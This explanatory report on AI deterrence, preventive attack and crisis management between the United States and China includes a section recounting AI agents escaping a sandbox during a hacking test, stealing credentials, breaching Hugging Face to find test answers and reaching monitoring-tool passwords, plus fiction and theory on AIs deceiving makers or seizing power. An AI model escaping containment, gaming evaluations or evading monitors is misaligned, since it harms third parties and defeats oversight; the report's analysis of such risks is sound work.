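| Spreading the work across many sites | It has to hit most of them | Slower communication between chips |
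| Putting the data centre underground | Ordinary missiles may not reach it | Years of delay and a very large bill |

Burying a data centre is the hardest of these. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Engineers would have trouble cooling it and could hardly expand it if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Spies and hackers could still get in. Hiding a better model inside a known data centre avoids this construction.

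Iran secretly built a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and after the plant was discovered in 2009, it told inspectors that threats of attack were the reason. The United States bombed the plant in 2025 despite its location. Iraq also turned to secrecy after Israel destroyed its Osirak reactor in 1981, putting more effort into the hidden enrichment programme that inspectors found a decade later. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq more determined to build one.

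If a state hardened its project and refused to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja would conclude that it had shown "belligerent intentions". But a peaceful state that fears an attack would also want stronger defences, as well as better computer security to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing its models. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might advise against the highest level of security, because it would stop rivals from seeing what a project was doing. Hendrycks and colleagues also want models kept away from terrorists, so they would need security that stopped terrorists but not Chinese and American spies.

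Stronger defences might also leave an attacker with only its most dangerous options. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats to fire missiles. Against a widely scattered project, an attacker might even consider the most extreme action on Delaney's list, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that could wreck electronics across the continental United States.

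### What deterrence would require

Suppose a government values superintelligence at 10, holding back at 4, and a project disabled by its rival at 0. Without the threat of sabotage, it would build openly. If its rival had a 90 percent chance of disabling an open project, building openly would be worth an average of 1, less than holding back, so the threat would deter it from building openly.

But the government could also hide the project. Say that hiding it reduces its value by 2, through added expense and slower research, and that the rival has a 30 percent chance of finding the project and stopping it in time. The hidden project is then worth 70 percent of 10, minus 2, which is 5. That is better than holding back, so the threat would lead the government to run the project in secret instead of openly. The government would hold back only if the rival had more than a 40 percent chance of finding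 and stopping the project.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of finding and stopping a hidden project needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| As above | 40% |
| Hiding costs 4 instead of 2 | 20% |
| A government whose hidden project is stopped also suffers a punishment worth 10 | 20% |
| A government that holds back has a 25 percent chance of losing everything in a mistaken attack | 50% |

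All these values are invented, but they show that deterrence depends on the rival's chance of both finding the project and stopping it. A rival with a 60 percent chance of finding the project and then a 60 percent chance of stopping it has an overall chance of 36 percent, below the 40 percent in the first row. Threatening punishment makes up for a weak search, but the punishment could start a war.

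The last row shows why a threat must come with a promise. A government gains less from holding back if its rival might attack anyway, so a nervous rival with poor intelligence could push it to pursue a project in secret. The government also gains less from holding back if it expects its rival to build superintelligence and use it to destroy the government.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI against another country's survival. They point out that a country that had become far more powerful might no longer care about the consequences of breaking its word, and that later leaders might not share the intentions of those who made the promise. They suggest, among other things, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern how AI models behave. They think a credible promise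 would be very hard to make if American dominance were certain, but easier if China doubted that dominance was possible or that Washington wanted it, because modest reassurance might then be enough.

Mazarr also recommends reassurance, including formal commitments by both countries not to attack each other's AI projects. He would combine this with hiding, dispersal, and learning as much as possible about Chinese AI. These measures work against each other, because if both countries hid more, each would know less about the other and find promises of restraint harder to believe.

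MAIM might also restrain the United States more than China, because a Chinese state project would probably be harder to track than American companies are. China's shortage of chips reduces this difference, since a serious project would need a noticeable share of the country's chips.

### When states attack first

A preventive attack is one that a state makes to stop a rival from becoming more powerful later. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers whether AGI could lead to one. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four factors that matter most in its analysis: how power is expected to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would stand to lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway.

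The danger is greatest if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be quick and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a country that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to fight.

An attack on a secret project is unlikely to work if nobody knows where the project is. But a government that suspects a hidden project may expect a sudden loss of power, and might attack the sites it knows about in case one of them is involved. Burdette and Demelash, like Mazarr, recommend dispersing and hardening data centres.

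Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low. Patell and Guest place this estimate at the low end of the debate and that of Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. MAIM's supporters worry mostly about an attack by the country that is behind. But a country that had built AGI in secret might attack its rivals' labs before they could catch up, and the rivals could not have threatened a project they didn't know about.

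### The American debate over China's bomb

In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China could test a bomb. A Pentagon report warned that Americans would have to think of "a possible 100 million deaths" whenever a serious conflict with China threatened, according to The Irish Times' *Military action to curb China's power debated*. The National Security Archive (2001) reports that President Kennedy and his advisers discussed bombing and covert paramilitary raids, and that his aides raised the subject with Taiwanese officials. According to Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Kennedy also talked about sending an "anonymous airplane" to carry out the attack.

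In 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. The Soviets weren't interested, and historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind.

*How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) recounts how the case for an attack weakened when Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied what a nuclear-armed China would do. Johnson expected China to behave much as before, such as by fighting border wars and supporting revolutionaries, and concluded that "present policies require no change". According to a White House official at the time, the study made preventive war largely irrelevant at the State Department.

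Johnson then wrote a paper on direct action against the Chinese facilities. Rostow sent it to the White House in April 1964 as the broad consensus of officials from several departments, including the Pentagon and the CIA (Rostow, 1964, *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*). Officials who examined the question that year expected that destroying China's plants for making bomb material would delay the programme by no more than four or five years. A longer delay would have required attacking research centres and scientists too. The officials also expected serious political damage, even from a covert attack if China discovered who was responsible.

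National security adviser McGeorge Bundy had written "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. But on 15 September 1964, he and other senior officials decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. At lunch that day, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said a Chinese test was inevitable and that he knew of no political action he would take if he learned the date (McCone, 1964, *Memorandum for the Record*). China tested its first bomb a month later, earlier than the CIA had expected.

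Burr's *The United States, China, and the Bomb* reports that the CIA also didn't know China had a working uranium enrichment plant. That plant had supplied the material for the bomb. If the Americans had attacked only the sites they thought were important, they might have missed the plant.

American officials therefore faced most of the problems that critics see in MAIM. They couldn't be sure of finding everything, they expected only a delay, and they feared a wider conflict even though China didn't yet have nuclear weapons. Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 also had none when other countries bombed their nuclear sites. Today, either the United States or China could respond to an attack on its data centres with nuclear weapons.

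Rusk and Bundy could also tell themselves that a Chinese bomb would change little. A government that expected to lose its independence to a rival's superintelligence would find it harder to dismiss the threat, and might accept risks that Rusk and Bundy refused.

Officials also decided in 1964 that they would reconsider attacking the nuclear sites if the United States found itself fighting China for some other reason. Delaney similarly argues that attacks on American data centres would seem less extreme if the two countries were already at war over Taiwan.

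## What happens if a rival's system is discovered only after it has acted?

If a state discovered a rival's AI system only after the system had acted, it would see the damage well before it understood the cause. It would have to respond while unsure whether the rival had attacked, had lost control of the system, or had nothing to do with the damage. A nuclear power with well-prepared forces could probably still retaliate after a single surprise, but leaders who feared losing that ability might start a war over an accident.

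### Covert operation, show of force or runaway system

What a surprised state can know and do depends on why the rival's system acted.

| Scenario | What the surprised state sees first | What it can't know | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert operation | Failures that look like faults or ordinary crime | Whether they have a common cause, and what else the system has got into | Disconnect and repair machines, gather evidence, protest in private, respond in kind |
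| Open show of force | A dramatic act, and perhaps a demand | Whether the rival can do it again, or do worse | Negotiate, call the rival's bluff, disperse its forces |
| Runaway system | Spreading failures, possibly in the rival's country too | Whether the rival is telling the truth about losing control | Cut off networks, work with the rival to stop the system |

A covert attacker gains by keeping its victim unsure. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of Congress played the American government during a crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. It attacked West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. The damage was modest, but a delay like this would come just as American leaders were trying to decide whether Beijing was signaling, preparing for war or starting one. The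 agent later targeted the data and software that schedule cargo, which could lead the Americans to make bad decisions without noticing that anything had failed.

After an open show of force, the victim knows who is responsible but has to guess what else the rival can do. Japan faced this problem in August 1945. After Hiroshima, the navy's chief of staff, Toyoda Soemu, thought the Americans could have only one or two more bombs ready. A captured American pilot who knew nothing about the bomb said under torture that there were a hundred, and the war minister passed this on to the cabinet. In fact, the Americans bombed Nagasaki on 9 August and expected to have a third bomb ready about a week later. An AI system's abilities would be even harder to estimate. If a system shut down a naval base, engineers might fix the flaw it had used, but they couldn't tell how quickly it would find another.

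If a system gets out of control, its makers may be as surprised as anyone. They would have records that could help to stop it, but handing those over would reveal secrets. They would probably first say that they hadn't ordered an attack, but a government that had ordered one would say the same thing.

### How long discovery took in three real cases

| Case | When it began | When someone noticed | Who noticed |
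|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | 2009, or by 2007 for an older version | June 2010, or 2013 for the older version | Antivirus companies |
| Espionage using Claude | Anthropic gave no date | September 2025 | Anthropic, the model's developer |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 10 July 2026 | By 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face, the victim |

Iran had good reason to expect sabotage, but it went at least a year without recognising that the Stuxnet software was damaging centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant. In the meantime, engineers replaced the broken machines. A small antivirus company in Belarus found the software in June 2010 while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting, and researchers took several more months to work out its purpose. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had built it, though neither government has officially admitted this.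 In 2013 the American company Symantec identified an older version that had been in circulation since at least 2007.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent. It could do this because the attackers were using a model on its own service. If a government used its own secret model, no outside company would be able to notice.

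The closest real case to a runaway system is the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability when they escaped from their sandbox. On 10 and 11 July 2026 they began breaking into Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system", but the company didn't know whose system it was. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes it as saying that the model was "still not known". OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. The company connected its agents to the breach the next day, ten days after the break-in began, and announced its involvement on 21 July.

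OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop. The staff who handled a related breakdown in early July didn't know what the first team had seen. As a result, OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing.

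Nobody outside OpenAI could easily have guessed the agents' motive. The agents had stolen passwords, divided up the work and spread through dozens of servers, much as a government's hackers might, but they were looking for answers to their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the answer they needed, because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would mark the test. OpenAI could reconstruct all this from records of the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face didn't have.

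Both companies were American and willing to cooperate. If the agents had broken into a Chinese state bank instead, Beijing would have known for several days that an unidentified AI was attacking it before an American company told it the attack was a mistake.

### An illustration: four days in 2027

The events and numbers in this example are invented. China is the surprised state.

On Monday, two Chinese ports and a payment network stop working. Engineers at each one blame a recent software update and don't know about the other failures.

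On Tuesday, investigators find the same intruder in all three networks. It works around the clock and faster than any human team could. They think there is a 50 percent chance that criminals are responsible, a 30 percent chance of a deliberate American attack, and a 20 percent chance that an American company has lost control of a system. Then they trace the activity to computers rented by an American AI lab.

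| Explanation | Probability before the trace | Chance of finding such a trace if it is true | Probability after the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 50% | 4% | 10% |
| American attack | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Runaway American system | 20% | 60% | 60% |

The investigators calculate the last column by multiplying the two numbers before it, which gives 2, 6 and 12 percent, and dividing each result by their total, 20 percent. The trace makes an accident the most likely explanation, because a government planning an attack would normally have disguised its origin.

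But if the investigators had never considered an accident, they would be choosing only between criminals and an American attack, and the same trace would make them 75 percent sure of an attack. Overlooking an accident is probably the easiest mistake to make, since governments have long experience of hostile hackers and very little of runaway AI. Investigators might instead assume an accident, which an attacker could exploit by making its operation look like one. If a deliberate attack were just as likely as an accident to leave this trace, the chance of an attack would be 56 percent.

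On Wednesday, the investigators try to estimate the system's abilities. They know of three successful break-ins. If the system tried only three times, it can probably get into almost anything. But it may have tried 300 times, with the 297 failures lost among the thousands of ordinary hacking attempts that large networks receive. Military engineers search the network that controls China's nuclear weapons and find nothing, either because the system isn't there or because it has hidden well. Foreign experts have tested the lab's public models, but nobody in Beijing knows how good its unreleased ones are.

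Beijing asks Washington for an explanation. American officials deny ordering an attack and say they are still looking into it. This is true, because the lab hasn't yet connected its experiment with what happened at the Chinese ports, but it sounds like stalling to Beijing.

On Thursday, China's leaders can retaliate or wait two days for more evidence. Suppose that retaliating against an accident would do China 100 units of harm, because it might start a war, and that waiting during a real attack would do 10. The expected harm of each choice is equal when the chance of an attack is about 91 percent. Retaliating now is better only above that level, so even officials who are 75 percent sure of an attack should wait.

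Suppose a general persuades the officials that the American system could disable China's nuclear forces during those two days, so that waiting during an attack would also mean a loss of 100. The threshold for striking then falls to 50 percent. Officials who put the chance of an attack at 30 percent would still wait, but those who had overlooked the possibility of an accident would strike.

With these numbers, starting a war looks better than waiting only if leaders both ignore the possibility of an accident and greatly overestimate the hidden system. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller says there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident. This example is consistent with that, because the AI causes the damage by accident but the leaders choose to retaliate.

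### What players did in simulation games

RAND has tested a similar situation in a two-hour exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs with 50 players in all, including current and former American officials. The players acted as the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that similar attacks were happening around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attacks and were taking over factories.

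The players' preferred response depended heavily on who or what they thought was responsible. They regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent China from making further moves, for instance around Taiwan. If a runaway AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to shut down networks. They saw that they couldn't mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed them towards more aggressive action.

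They found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the intruder might have entered. They also wanted to be able to tell quickly whether an AI had attacked on purpose or by accident, and to set up a back channel to China before any crisis.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a companion report on a scenario called Two Moonshots, found that players who believed the first mover would gain a large advantage wanted more aggressive action and were more willing to bypass normal procedures. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In those exercises, international talks were too slow for the crisis, and the governments depended on whatever the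 AI's developer chose to tell them.

In *Intelligence Rising*, a longer game, players compete to build the most advanced AI over several simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, divided into teams representing the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. Teams could keep their research and other actions secret.

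Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. Teams that had neglected security often discovered near the end that a rival had what they had spent the whole game building. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing, and in a few, players used nuclear weapons. The few agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly often broke down because somebody cheated. Facilitators nearly always gave a team about to deploy the most advanced kind of AI the option of delaying because of safety concerns, but no team took it.

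The results are weak evidence about how often such things would happen in reality. The three facilitators had helped design the game, made many of its rulings and then wrote the study. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules gave each team its own conditions for winning, and dice decided whether the final AI was safe. The players were mostly Western and had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave. The games are more useful for finding plausible mistakes, such as putting off security.

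*AI 2027*, which AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a work of fiction by forecasters. In the story, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American model early in 2027. The company detects the theft but can't undo it, and the president orders cyberattacks in return. The attacks achieve little because China has put much of its compute in a heavily protected site. Later, the company's best AI secretly works against its makers, and the public learns of the danger from a leaked memo. In one of the story's two endings, the company slows down and regains control. In the other, American and Chinese AI systems conspire to kill nearly everyone, and people discover the plot too late. These events are invented, so the story isn't evidence that they are likely. Its most useful idea for a government preparing for a crisis is that both countries' leaders could be surprised at once.

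### Could one surprise be decisive?

Nick Bostrom argues in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that whether one project can dominate the world depends largely on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Competing projects are often months or a few years apart. If the transition takes years, several projects will probably be going through it at once, and none may gain a decisive lead. If it takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins. Its system could then invent new weapons, break into computers and plan its moves, possibly in secret until it was ready to act.

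A country with such an advantage might not use it. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and didn't conquer the world. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with its own goals would be more likely to use its advantage than a country would be, because it might be less worried about risk and wouldn't have to persuade a divided government.

James Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues considers why even a superintelligence might be unable to protect a state from nuclear retaliation. The state would have to destroy nearly all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or intercept nearly all of them in flight. Nobody could properly rehearse either operation, and each would involve thousands of steps that could go wrong. The defender could use decoys, keep its command systems off outside networks and make some decisions at random. If a general tossed a coin in a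 private room to choose between two plans, a superintelligence couldn't predict the result without information from inside the room.

A disarming attack would have to be extremely reliable. If a rival has 200 weapons and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 13 percent. Even at 99.9 percent, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one survives.

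This assumes the outcomes are independent, but one hidden flaw in a command network could stop many weapons from working at once. Fearon replies that such damage would be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender could repair its communications.

He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The United States is far stronger than North Korea but can't safely invade it. By the same reasoning, a country with much better AI would still have to fear a weaker nuclear power that cared more about the outcome.

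Fearon has the stronger case on disarming attacks, provided that the defender prepares in time. Dispersing weapons and rebuilding command systems can take years, so a state that learned of its rival's system only when the system acted would have to rely on the defences it already had. China would probably be in more danger than the United States, because its nuclear arsenal is much smaller. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against forces that haven't adapted. He doesn't know what anyone could do against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he thinks mind control on that scale is fanciful.

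Even a reliable nuclear deterrent protects a country from only some losses. Nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over stolen research or a week without card payments, so a rival could do a lot of harm in small steps. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that publicly known cyber operations have mostly lacked strategic importance, mainly because skilled people were scarce. AI could remove that shortage, so a surprise attack could be far worse than any cyberattack so far without being decisive.

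Nuclear deterrence also offers little protection against a runaway system, because such a system has no cities to lose. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI that threatens security as an agent in its own right. Bostrom's argument covers this case, since his main concern is that a superintelligence might take power for itself.

The risk of war may depend more on what leaders believe than on which scholar is right. Fearon thinks a carefully planned first strike is less likely than one that grows out of each side's fear of the other during a crisis. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that fear of a first strike could make states quick to use force, even if that fear were unjustified.

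### Crisis communication and launch decisions

The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to would be most useful in the first few days, before either government had committed itself. A government whose company had lost control of a system would need to do more than deny an attack. It could share records of what the system had done and shut down the machines involved while the other side's experts watched. A government in the middle of a covert attack would be much less willing to do either. Because both steps would expose secrets, officials would need to agree in advance on what they would share. They would also need their own companies to report accidents quickly so that they could explain them to the other side.

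A crisis line helps only if the other government answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. The AI system might also have broken into the equipment officials were using to talk, a danger that players in one of RAND's exercises raised. Axios reports a small real example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents gained access to passwords for the company's own security monitoring tool. A crisis line would therefore be safer on equipment kept apart from ordinary networks.

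In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues note that several countries have given such assurances, but they doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as the "dead hand", so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. A government that feared a sudden AI attack on its command network might want something similar. That would be especially dangerous if an accident disrupted the network, because an automatic system would have little chance of distinguishing the accident from an attack.

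A human decision-maker also needs time and independent information. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported it as a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve many more missiles, and ground radar hadn't detected any. If one AI system had combined the satellite and radar data into a single warning, he might have had nothing to check it against.

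Weapons that can survive a first strike give leaders more time, because leaders can wait without losing them. In the illustration, the general's argument would have failed if China's leaders had known that their nuclear forces would still work on Saturday. They would have needed to be 91 percent sure of an attack before retaliating, instead of 50 percent.
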